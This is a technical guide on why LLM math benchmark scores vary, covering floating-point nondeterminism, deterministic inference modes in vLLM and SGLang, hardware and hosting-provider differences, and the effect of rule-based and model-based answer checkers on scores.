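| GPUs | Batch size | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
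|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 46.67 | 43.33 | 87.0 | 86.8 |
| 2 | 16 | 46.67 | 43.33 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| 2 | 32 | 36.67 | 43.33 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 43.33 | 43.33 | 85.4 | 86.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 53.33 | 43.33 | 88.6 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 32 | 46.67 | 43.33 | 87.0 | 87.0 |

In BF16, the AIME score ranges over 16.7 points (5 of 30 questions) and the MATH-500 score over 3.2 points (16 of 500). The MATH-500 score is more stable because gains and losses cancel out better over 500 questions than over 30, and because the model solves most MATH-500 problems however its solution begins. Across the 12 BF16 settings, though, the model's responses to 99.6% of the MATH-500 questions differed somewhere, and their lengths had an average standard deviation of about 2,800 tokens.

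An evaluator can't keep scores stable by choosing a particular batch size or GPU count, because Yuan and colleagues found no clear pattern in which settings made scores vary most. They didn't test very large models, so how much those models' scores vary is unknown.

Despite this variation, the model scored about as well on average in BF16 as in FP32. In a second experiment, with sampling at temperature 0.7, Yuan and colleagues averaged 64 attempts at each AIME question in each of the six A100 settings. The mean over the settings was 54.9% in BF16 and 54.4% in FP32. On MATH-500, with four attempts per question, both formats averaged about 90.7% or 90.8%. *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (2026), which studies a different way of batching prompts, likewise found that rounding changed individual answers without systematically changing their quality.

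### Calculating in 32 bits

The simplest remedy is to run the whole model in FP32. According to Yuan and colleagues, this doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. The weights alone of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 32 gigabytes instead of 16.

Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before each multiplication. All the arithmetic is in FP32, but the GPU never holds a full FP32 copy of the model. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32 and was about as stable. With it, the DeepSeek Qwen model scored 43.33% on AIME in all six A100 settings, and 86.6% or 86.8% on MATH-500. LayerCast only saves memory, so evaluators should expect it to run at roughly the speed of full FP32. Yuan and colleagues have released it as a patch for vLLM.

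FP32 makes rounding errors much smaller, but the order of addition can still vary, so the errors can occasionally change which token is chosen when the top two are almost equally likely. The DeepSeek Qwen model's responses to 5.8% of the MATH-500 questions differed across the 12 FP32 settings.

### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab instead accepted the rounding errors and made them the same every time. Its method is batch-invariant computation, in which a request's result doesn't depend on the size or contents of its batch. The company rewrote the kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU) for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that involve long sums.

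For the first two, the main step is to divide the work the same way at every batch size, even when that leaves some cores idle. Attention is harder because its sums grow with the length of the text, and splitting them among cores is often necessary for speed. A standard kernel might split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250, but the number of parts depends on how much other work the GPU has. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each part instead, so with parts of 256 tokens, the same text always becomes three full parts and one of 232.

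With these kernels, all 1,000 responses to the Feynman prompt were identical. The kernels were slower than standard vLLM, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test with 1,000 short responses from Qwen3 8B.

Results can still vary with the number of GPUs when the order of operations within each GPU is fixed. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, tested Qwen3 8B with one, two, four and eight GPUs and three batch sizes, using sampling with fixed seeds. In ordinary BF16, the 12 settings gave 12 different responses to every AIME 2024 question. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average number of different responses per question to 7.87. Changing only the GPU count gave AIME scores with a standard deviation of more than 4 points.

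Their solution always adds numbers in the same pairs, then adds the pairs in the same way:

((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

The order of the calculation stays the same whether one GPU does all of it, two do half each, or four take one pair each. Combined with batch-invariant kernels, this method produced the same response to each question in all 12 settings.

The measured costs come from different models, GPUs and workloads, so they are only a rough guide:

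| Method | Extra time compared with ordinary 16-bit inference |
|---|---|
| Full FP32, according to Yuan and colleagues | about 100% |
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM, measured by Thinking Machines Lab | 62% |
| Batch-invariant kernels in SGLang, measured by Zhang and colleagues | 10–33% |
| The same, with identical results for different GPU counts | 22–63% |

### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

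Evaluators no longer need to install special kernels themselves, since vLLM and SGLang both have a built-in mode for this.

Setting the environment variable VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT to 1 turns on vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which was still in beta in late November 2026. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, the output then doesn't depend on the batch size or the order of requests in the batch. The mode originally required an H100 or newer Nvidia data-centre GPU, but it now also supports older models such as the A100, AMD's Instinct GPUs and some Intel processors. When several GPUs are used, the mode adds their subtotals in a fixed order, so the batch size shouldn't matter there either, but results on two GPUs may still differ from results on four. The mode may also slow inference, though the documentation doesn't give a figure.

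The option `--enable-deterministic-inference` turns on SGLang's deterministic mode. LMSYS, the organization behind SGLang, reported in its announcement, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (September 2025), that the mode made Qwen3 8B 24% to 55% slower, depending on the attention software and text length. At the time, the mode supported only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and was deterministic on at most two GPUs. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, also covers a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and lists attention software for Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei Ascend hardware. The mode also makes sampling repeatable, with a default seed of 42.

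*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested both modes on an H200 with vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19. It compared the logits bit by bit, which is stricter than comparing the text. The tests varied the batch, the way the engine split long prompts and its reuse of stored calculations. They also compared processing a text all at once with generating it token by token.

With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode produced matching results in all 784 comparisons with either of two attention programs, FlashAttention 3 and Triton. SGLang's mode also matched in all comparisons with FlashAttention 3. With Triton, it matched in every comparison between batches, but in only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading a text and generating it. This mismatch could affect an evaluation if the engine ran short of memory, discarded the stored calculations for a half-finished response and had to redo them.

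With Gemma 3 4B, both modes failed even when only the batch changed, and only 65% to 86% of those comparisons matched, depending on the engine and the attention program. In some layers Gemma 3 attends only to recent text, and FlashAttention 3 uses the longest text in the batch to decide how to apply this limit, so other requests can still affect the arithmetic. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, although Gemma 2 is, so the list is worth checking before relying on the mode.

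Several research systems try to reduce the slowdown from deterministic inference. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request needing determinism can force its whole batch through the slower kernels, cutting throughput by 56%. It uses fast kernels first, then checks the tokens and redoes any that don't match. Avoiding a slowdown for the other requests matters more to a company serving the public than to an evaluator, who probably wants every request to be repeatable. *CoRun* (2026) and BlockLock keep the standard kernels but hold the shape of the batch constant, padding it where necessary. One version of BlockLock had more than twice the throughput of vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it guarantees determinism only for one fixed batch size and layout.

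None of these modes guarantees the same output if the GPU type, number format or software version changes, so the evaluator has to keep those fixed too.

### Repeating a run and estimating accuracy

Deterministic inference is most useful for testing whether a change has any effect. If an evaluator edits only the prompt template, any difference between two deterministic runs comes from the edit. Deterministic inference also lets someone with the same setup reproduce a disputed response exactly.

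Controlling rounding errors can make a score repeatable without making it a good estimate of the model's ability. With greedy decoding, the DeepSeek Qwen model scored 43.33% on AIME in all six FP32 settings on the A100. With sampling and 64 attempts per question, it scored between 53.4% and 55.6% in the same settings. Repeating the greedy run would not have revealed this gap of about 11 points.

Unlucky rounding explains only a little of that gap, because the six greedy runs in BF16 averaged 45.6%. Most of it seems to come from greedy decoding itself, which also scored about 4 points lower than sampling on MATH-500. Measuring the model's performance with sampling therefore requires sampled runs.

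Averaging many sampled attempts also reduces the effect of rounding. For the same model on AIME in BF16, the standard deviation across the six A100 settings was 5.4 points with greedy decoding, 1.7 with 16 sampled attempts per question and 0.4 with 64. FP32 was no more stable than BF16 with 64 attempts, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend using several sampled runs when resources allow, and reporting the average response length and error bars alongside the mean score. They recommend FP32 only for evaluations that rely on a single greedy run.

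The two aims are compatible if each attempt has its own recorded seed, the harness passes that seed to the engine, and the engine runs in deterministic mode. If the harness sends no seed, SGLang uses its default of 42, which can make every attempt a copy of the first. vLLM's default seed carries the same risk.

Before relying on a deterministic mode, the evaluator should run a few dozen questions twice with identical batches and compare the token IDs. If these differ, something other than batching is causing the difference, as with cuDNN on the H100. The evaluator should then change the batch size, shuffle the questions and compare again.

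The test questions should vary in length, because a test at a single length and batch size could pass even with the deterministic mode switched off. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's BF16 tests without a deterministic mode, texts of 512 tokens showed no numerical differences at batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. With texts of 384 tokens, about 54% of positions differed at batch sizes of 8 and 16, but none differed at 32.

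## Moving an evaluation to another machine or provider

The same evaluation script can give a different score on another rented virtual machine. The new machine may have a different GPU model, driver, CPU or amount of memory. Its libraries may also differ, because a setup script without version numbers installs whatever is newest that day. Evaluators who use a model through a hosting company usually can't see any of these details.

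### What a container keeps the same

Many evaluators package their software in a container, usually with Docker. A container holds a program together with its libraries, so every machine that runs it uses the same versions. The container still uses the hardware, the core of the operating system and the GPU driver of the machine it runs on.

| Part of the setup | Does a container fix it? | How a difference can change the score |
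|---|---|---|
| Harness, engine, answer checker and other libraries | Yes | Different prompts, text or grading |
| GPU driver | No | It compiles some GPU code, which can alter rounding |
| GPU model and number of GPUs | No | Different kernels and different rounding |
| GPU memory | No | Fewer or more requests fit into a batch |
| CPU and main memory | No | Timeouts, crashes and lost responses |
| Model weights | Only if they are inside the container | The developer may have updated the files |
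| Launch options | Only if they are stored with it | Different length limits, number formats or defaults |

The same library versions can do the arithmetic differently on two machines because the libraries select kernels to suit the GPU. This is one reason the GPU type affected responses in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

A container starts from a stored file called an image, which evaluators often identify by a tag such as "v0.31.0". The publisher can later attach the same tag to a different image. A digest is safer because Docker calculates it from the image's contents. The evaluator should also keep the finished image, since rebuilding it from the same instructions can install newer libraries.

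Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* shows how much has to be recorded besides the container image. For six models that the company runs itself, it lists the GPU, number format and main launch options, along with the CUDA version for five of them and the exact weight revision for three. One entry specifies the ARM build of a vLLM image, because a machine with another type of CPU would download a different build under the same tag. For another model, the company added a bug fix to a development image, so downloading that image alone wouldn't reproduce its setup.

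### The same models on five clusters

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters with different GPU types and memory. On AIME 2024, scores differed by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and by up to 6 points for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B. Scores also differed between clusters on MATH-500 and on AMC 2023, a set of 40 contest problems. The team used a Docker image, so different library versions probably don't explain the differences.

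Some of this variation would occur even if the hardware had no effect. The team averaged AIME scores over ten seeds, and in a separate set of ten-seed runs, the standard deviation between seeds was 6.0 points for Open-RS1 and 6.3 for the DeepSeek model. Averaging ten runs divides these figures by √10, giving about 1.9 and 2.0 points. With five clusters, chance alone would then produce a gap of about 4.5 points between the highest and lowest averages.

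For the DeepSeek model, chance would produce a gap of 6 points or more about one time in five, so that result is unremarkable. For Open-RS1, chance would produce a gap of 8 points or more only about one time in 40, which is some evidence of a real difference between clusters. But ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the paper doesn't specify which of three OpenRS models was run on the clusters. If it was Open-RS2, whose standard deviation was 7.7 points, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

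Even if the 8-point gap is real, the experiment can't identify its cause, because the GPU, its memory and the rest of the machine could all differ between clusters. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore standardized the machine as well as the software, publishing their Docker image with instructions for renting a specific type of machine with one A100 GPU, eight virtual CPU cores and 128 gigabytes of memory.

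### The same engines on another GPU

Pape and colleagues ran a more controlled test when they repeated part of their engine comparison on an Nvidia L40 instead of an H100, again with greedy decoding. The GSM8K scores, in percent, were:

| Engine | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, L40 | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, H100 | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, L40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 84.23 | 83.93 | 78.47 | 78.01 |
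| llama.cpp | 84.15 | 84.00 | 78.24 | 78.24 |
| LMDeploy | 84.53 | 84.76 | 73.54 | 73.31 |
| Ollama | 74.30 | 73.31 | 61.87 | 61.71 |
| SGLang | 84.23 | 83.62 | 78.24 | 78.92 |
| vLLM | 83.85 | 84.08 | 78.32 | 78.54 |

Changing the GPU changed scores by at most one point, or 13 questions, while changing the engine changed them by 10 to 17 points. Seven of the 12 scores were lower on the L40, four were higher and one was the same, so neither GPU was consistently better. Small differences between engines did not always hold across GPUs. For example, the DeepSeek model scored highest with transformers on the H100 but with SGLang on the L40.

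Individual answers can change more than the total score. Vincebye and SafeAnd, in *[HER Hack-Astron #6] Spark-X2.5 Math Reasoning*, ran 20 GSM8K questions with greedy decoding in BF16 on an Intel GPU and an Nvidia GPU, and got the same final answer on 15. They attribute some of the five differences to rounding and some to the program that extracted the answers. With so few questions, the 25% disagreement rate is a very rough estimate.

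### A study that found almost no difference

De Curtò, de Zarzà and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Reasoning Capabilities in Foundation Models*, conclude that reasoning quality depends on the model, not the machine. Using the same serving settings on a supercomputer, a cloud service and a university cluster, they report less than 3% variation.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The team ran nine models on the cloud service but ran none of them on the other two systems, so those results can't show whether a model's score stays the same between systems. The paper compares only two models across the supercomputer and the cluster, on 19 problems from eight subjects. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.593 on the supercomputer and 0.576 on the cluster, and Phi-3 scored 0.623 and 0.616. The paper lists Phi-3-small for the supercomputer, but the cluster ran Phi-3-mini, so the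 two Phi-3 scores may come from different models. Mistral 7B also ran on both systems, and its score rose from 0.357 to 0.381, a relative change of 6.7%, but the paper leaves it out of the comparison.

A separate program calculated these scores by turning each response and its reference solution into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then measuring how similar the two lists were. The scores therefore aren't percentages of correct answers. A response with the right method but a wrong final number can get most of the credit, whereas it would get none on AIME.

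Both studies can be right, because they tested models under different conditions. De Curtò and colleagues cut responses off at 300 tokens and used a temperature of 0.2, so two responses had little chance to diverge. The supercomputer's H100s and the cluster's H200s are also the same generation of Nvidia GPUs, and both systems used vLLM. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens at a temperature of 0.8.

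The two studies' main figures also measure different things. The 8-point difference is the largest gap among five clusters on a 30-question exam, while the 2.9% is a relative change between two averages. Both studies would be consistent with a hardware effect of about one point, as in the L40 test, if chance caused most of the variation on AIME. None of these experiments rules out a larger effect on hard problems with long solutions.

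### Settings that change with the machine

Moving to new hardware often brings new settings, which can affect scores far more than the hardware itself. In the Spark-X2.5 evaluation, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 25% of 200 MATH-500 problems on an Nvidia machine. Another user then tested the model on an AMD graphics card and reported 74 correct answers out of 100.

The length limit was probably the most important difference. The original evaluation stopped every response at 512 tokens, while the second allowed 4,096. In the second evaluation, 61% of responses were longer than 512 tokens. The engine, sampling settings, prompt, checker and selection of problems also differed, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. In a further test with compressed weights, the second user changed only the limit, from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, and the score rose from 68% to 83%.

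The number of responses that hit the length limit is one of the first things to compare after a move. Without that count, someone who saw the two scores might have concluded that the AMD card tripled the model's ability.

### How a slow CPU can lower a score

Grading usually runs on the CPU, and its speed can affect scores when the checker has a time limit. SymPy can check most answers for symbolic equivalence almost instantly, but a few complicated expressions can take very long. A checker may stop a comparison after a few seconds to avoid holding up the evaluation, and count the answer as wrong. The time limit depends on the checker and its version.

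Suppose a comparison needs three seconds of CPU time and the limit is five seconds of elapsed time. On an idle CPU core, it finishes in time and the checker awards the point. If another process takes half of the core's time, the comparison takes six seconds and the checker marks the correct answer wrong. Running more checking processes than the machine has cores can have the same effect.

This kind of timeout can only lower a score, while rounding can move it either way. None of the hardware comparisons above measured the effect separately, so its size is unknown. It probably matters more on MATH than on AIME, whose whole-number answers are quick to compare.

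An evaluator can measure the effect of checker timeouts by regrading the saved responses on an idle machine with a longer time limit. If some verdicts change from wrong to correct, timeouts were lowering the score. It also helps if the checker records timeouts separately from wrong answers. The harness needs to do the same, because it may stop waiting for an overloaded engine and grade an empty response.

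### The same weights from different hosting companies

Many companies host open models and sell access to them. Each company chooses the engine, number format and hardware, and can change any of them without telling its customers.

Artificial Analysis' test of gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, in which an outdated version of vLLM lowered Azure's score, found differences at other companies too. Willison reported the median scores over 32 runs, in percent, and updated them five days later:

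| Hosting company | 15 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Google Vertex | not tested | 83.3 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | not listed |

With 32 runs per company, chance might explain Parasail's one-question gap, but not gaps of three or four questions. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of models, which probably explains its much lower score. Willison had no explanation for Amazon's score. Groq's and Azure's scores both rose to 93.3% within five days, so a hosted model's score needs to be reported with the date of the test.

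Artificial Analysis has since built a broader comparison, the Endpoint Accuracy Index. The company runs each model on its own servers and reports every provider's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy measured there. The index combines tool use, hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam (an academic test that includes mathematics) and recall from long documents, so it doesn't measure math alone.

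Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* lists results for gpt-oss-120b from 70% of the reference at Cloudflare to 101% at Amazon. DeepInfra sells two versions of the model. The standard version produced 45 tokens a second and reached 97% of the reference, while the "Turbo" version produced 180 tokens a second and reached 84%. The provider's name therefore does not always identify what an evaluator tested.

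Length limits are again a major cause. In its announcement of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the services with the tightest output limits for GLM-5.2, another open model, scored half the reference or less on Humanity's Last Exam. On some services, gpt-oss-120b also reasoned much less at the same requested effort. The lowest-scoring services for both models produced about half as many tokens as the reference, a difference an evaluator can detect without grading any answers. Most companies hosting DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, matched the reference.

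Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, built a test for hosting companies after users reported strange benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of those reports to wrong decoding settings. The test therefore first checks that the service applies temperature and top_p correctly, and runs benchmarks only if it does.

AIME 2025 is one of those benchmarks because long solutions can expose faults that short ones hide, such as errors in the engine's stored calculations or damage from compressing the weights. Moonshot's own service averaged 98.4% over 32 runs, which other companies can use as a target. The announcement gives no math scores for those companies. The full set of tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

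Some evaluators use a router, a service that passes each request to one of several hosting companies. *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* (Higton, Tucker and Barrie, 2026) tested one router, OpenRouter, by having models classify sentences from British political manifestos 100 times each at temperature 0. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of the sentences received the same label every time. The labels never varied on the researchers' own hardware.

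Choosing one company in the router's settings wouldn't fully solve this, because for five of the eight models, most of the variation occurred within a single company's service. The study tested sentence classification rather than math, and labels can change without changing the average score, so it doesn't show how much a router would affect a benchmark result. Still, its findings mean that a disputed response may be impossible to reproduce. Pape and colleagues recommend that evaluators who have to use a router record which company answered each request and whether the router retried any requests or switched companies.

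### Accepting a new machine

Before a move, the evaluator needs a record from the old machine with a fixed set of questions, the token IDs of each prompt, the responses, the checker's verdicts and the scores from several runs. The evaluator should also set a tolerance (the largest acceptable difference in score) before seeing results from the new machine.

The test that takes the least compute is to regrade the saved responses on the new machine under the same load as a real evaluation. Every verdict should match the old one. A mismatch can reveal timeouts or an unintended change to the checker or its libraries.

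The evaluator then sends the same questions to the model on the new machine. The prompts' token IDs and the settings should match exactly. If the software, GPU type and number of GPUs are also the same, and the engine's deterministic mode supports the model, the responses should match too. On a different GPU they often won't, so the evaluator has to compare average scores over several runs. Average response length and the number of truncated or empty responses should also be close to the old values.

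The smallest difference this comparison can detect depends on the benchmark. On AIME, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs and ten runs on each machine, the margin of error for the difference is about 6 points either way. Reducing it to 2 points would take nearly 80 runs on each machine. If MATH-500 scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, five runs on each machine give a margin of about 1.5 points. MATH-500 is therefore the better benchmark for comparing scores, though a few AIME problems are worth adding to test long responses.

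A very small test will almost never find a statistically significant difference between two machines, so failing to find one doesn't prove that they are equivalent. A stricter rule is to accept the new machine only if the entire range within the margin of error falls inside the tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 points and a margin of 1.5, a machine that scores 0.4 points lower passes, since the true difference is probably between 1.9 points lower and 1.1 points higher. A machine that scores 1 point lower needs more runs before the evaluator can accept it.

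If the new machine doesn't reproduce the old score, the evaluator can run the old container image on it with the old launch options. If the score then returns to its old value, the cause is in the software or settings. If it doesn't, the driver and the hardware are the next things to check. If nobody can find the cause, it is safest to rerun every model in the comparison on the new machine instead of mixing old and new scores.

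The same procedure works for a hosted model, with a copy on the evaluator's own hardware as the reference. The provider may update its software partway through an evaluation, so passing once isn't enough. Running the fixed questions at the beginning and again at the end can catch such a change if its effect on the score exceeds the margin of error.

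## Extracting and checking the final answer

The answer checker alone can make the same model look weak or nearly perfect at math. According to *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), three checkers scored the same Qwen3-8B responses to MATH-500 at 18.55%, 78.15% and 96.35%.

### How a checker reaches a verdict

A rule-based checker works through a fixed series of steps. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes a typical checker for MATH:

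1. Extraction: the checker tries several search patterns in order. It looks first for the last `\boxed{}` in the response, matching opening and closing braces so that it gets the whole of an answer like `\frac{3}{4}`. If there is no box, it looks for "the final answer is".
2. Normalization: the checker tidies both the extracted answer and the reference answer. It removes units, currency symbols and digit separators, and writes fractions and roots in one style. If the two strings now match, it accepts the answer.
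3. Numerical comparison: if both answers are plain numbers, the checker accepts them when they differ by no more than 0.000001.
4. Symbolic comparison: a parser converts both answers into algebraic expressions. The checker subtracts one from the other, simplifies the result, and accepts the answer if nothing is left. It gives up after five seconds.

Math-Verify works in much the same way. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) explains that a library called latex2sympy2_extended turns the LaTeX into SymPy expressions, which SymPy then compares. Math-Verify can also compare sets, and in an example from its README, *Math-Verify*, it accepts {1, 2, 3, 4} when the reference answer is {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4}. The reference answer has to come first in the comparison, because swapping the order can change the result.

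The extraction rule can change the score even when every answer is a simple number. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) applied three rules to the same saved GSM8K responses. Taking the last number gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after the marker `####` gave 87.87%. A looser search for phrases such as "answer is" gave only 54.59%, partly because it picked up intermediate calculations. Although the last-number rule scored highest, the MATH checker above deliberately omits it because a number in the middle of a MATH solution can match the reference answer by chance, producing a false positive.

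Three examples show where the steps succeed and fail. In the first, the reference answer is `\sqrt{8}` and the response ends in `\boxed{2\sqrt{2}}`. The checker extracts `2\sqrt{2}`, which doesn't match the reference string even after normalization. But both expressions evaluate to about 2.828427, so the numerical comparison accepts the answer.

In the second example, the reference answer is `\frac{p-q}{2}` and the box contains `\frac{1}{2}(p - q)`. The strings differ again, and the checker can't compare them as numbers because they contain variables. The parser turns both into expressions, their difference simplifies to zero, and the checker accepts the answer.

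The third answer, from the Open LLM Leaderboard, is (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞). The leaderboard's old checker could find an answer like this in the response, but its parser couldn't read intervals. The checker therefore had nothing to compare with the reference answer and marked the response wrong. Math-Verify parses the same text as a union of two open intervals.

A parser can also extract only part of an answer. In an example from Hugging Face, a response ended in the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, and the old parser extracted only the 0. If the parser had also reduced the reference answer to 0, the checker would have accepted any equation ending in "= 0".

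As with timeouts, it helps if the checker records parsing failures separately from answers it compared and rejected, because a parsing failure points to a fault in the parser, while a rejected answer may simply be wrong. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* does this by returning an error whenever Math-Verify can't parse one of the two answers.

### The re-scoring of the Open LLM Leaderboard

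In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the old answer checker on its Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models on MATH-Hard. On average, models got credit for 61 more problems, which raised their scores by 4.66 points.

The gains were very uneven. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models. The average gain was 8.27 points on algebra problems and 6.93 on prealgebra, but some models gained nearly 90 points on these subsets. The top 20 on MATH-Hard changed completely, with Nvidia's AceMath models in the lead and models derived from Qwen just below them. On the overall leaderboard, which combined several benchmarks, the top four stayed the same, but many other models rose 200 places or more.

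The old rules caused correct answers to be marked wrong at each stage. The extraction rule required the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." DeepSeek models usually put their answers in a box instead, so the checker didn't find them. The parser couldn't read matrices, intervals or percentages. The comparison rejected 0.333333 for 1/3 and "k = 1" for 1, and it could reject a matrix or set identical to the reference answer.

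Hugging Face attributes the large gains in algebra to answers written as sets and matrices, but it didn't measure how many points models had lost because of each rule. The ranking changed because each model's loss depended on how it wrote its answers. If every model had lost the same 4.66 points, the ranking would have stayed the same.

### Separating extraction from symbolic equivalence

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* measures the stages separately. For each model, it uses eight responses to every MATH-500 and AIME problem, including 4,000 responses for MATH-500. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but the Qwen3 models had learned in training to put their final answers in a box and often left that line out.

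The first checker looks only for the "Answer:" line and compares strings after normalization. The second also looks for a box if there is no such line. The third is Math-Verify. Their scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Benchmark | "Answer:" line, string comparison | Box added, string comparison | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 18.55 | 78.15 | 96.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 5.00 | 73.33 | 75.83 |
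| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 2.92 | 65.42 | 66.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 35.05 | 71.73 | 94.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 2.08 | 76.67 | 80.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 2.92 | 68.75 | 70.42 |

For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, looking for a boxed answer raised the score by 59.60 points, or 2,384 more responses marked correct. Switching to Math-Verify added another 18.20 points, or 728 responses, which the post attributes to symbolic equivalence.

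Some of those 18.20 points probably come from Math-Verify's extraction and normalization rules rather than its check for symbolic equivalence. In one recovered answer, the response had brackets around 1/2 and the reference answer didn't, which is more a difference in formatting than in algebra. AIME answers are whole numbers, so symbolic equivalence should barely matter, yet Math-Verify's scores were still 1.25 to 3.33 points higher than the second checker's.

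The split also depends on the order of the changes. Symbolic comparison can't help when the checker has extracted nothing, so introducing it before the search for a boxed answer would probably have added less than 18.20 points, and the search would then have added more than 59.60.

The 59.60-point loss also depends on the mismatch between the prompt and the models' usual answer format. A prompt that asked for a boxed answer would probably remove most of the loss, and further training can change the format a model uses.

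### Error rates of rule-based checkers

None of these comparisons shows how many of the extra accepted answers are correct. Finding out requires labeling the answers independently. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, collected 8,000 responses to problems from four math datasets and had GPT-4o label each one. On a sample of 1,000 responses, its labels agreed closely with those of two people (Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement).

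They report two measures:

precision = correct answers accepted / all answers accepted

recall = correct answers accepted / all correct answers

Low precision means many false positives among the accepted answers, and low recall means many false negatives. For responses from DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, the results were:

| Checker | Precision | Recall, MATH | Recall, DeepScaleR | Recall, ORZ-Math | Recall, Skywork-OR1 |
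|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mostly string matching) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Math-Verify | 0.99–1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

When these checkers accept an answer, it is almost always correct, but even the best reject about 5% of correct answers on MATH. One rejected answer was 45° where the reference answer was π/4. At that rate, a model that solves 90% of the problems would score about 85.5%. The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers on harder datasets and from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers.

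Math-Verify's recall isn't 0.95 on every set of responses, though. Qwen3-8B scored 96.35%, but it could have scored at most 95% if Math-Verify had rejected 5% of its correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An evaluator therefore has to measure recall on the responses being scored.

An earlier study, *MARIO Eval* (Zhang, Li and Fan, 2024), compared checkers' verdicts with human labels for one model's answers to all 5,000 MATH test problems. The original MATH checker matched the labels on 92.5% of the answers, two checkers from later projects on about 86%, and the study's own checker on 97.2%. The study's checker first identifies the answer's type. For example, (−1, 3) can be a point, an interval or a pair of roots, and (3, −1) is the same answer if the question asks for roots but not if it asks for a point.

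Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested checkers without labelling responses by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection must therefore be a false negative. Four checker setups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were meant to handle. The two lowest results, 53.8% and 79.9%, came from Math-Verify with different extraction settings. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's default LaTeX setup.

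A string-based checker did best in Xin's audit, but string comparison did much worse than Math-Verify on the Qwen3 responses. These findings are compatible because about half of Xin's tests involved spaces or punctuation, whereas real responses contain a different mix of variations. Xin's percentages are therefore not estimates of how many points a model loses on a benchmark because of the checker.

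The name of a library isn't enough to identify a checker. In a manual audit of MATH-500 answers, *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that Math-Verify failed to match `\dfrac{1}{4}` with `\frac{1}{4}`, two typesetting commands for the same fraction. On the Qwen3 responses, Math-Verify handled the same difference correctly. Different settings or versions could explain the discrepancy.

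### Language models as checkers

A language model can read the question along with the reference answer and the answer being checked, so it can recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (*Reasoning over mathematical objects*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with Math-Verify on advanced problems whose answers are equations, matrices and similar objects. They sampled 200 answers on which the checkers disagreed, 100 accepted only by o3 and 100 accepted only by Math-Verify. Two people labelled each answer. They agreed on 168, and o3 was right on 94.05% of those. In one symbolic failure, SymPy didn't match −4in with −4ni because the reference answer had the imaginary unit i in a different font.

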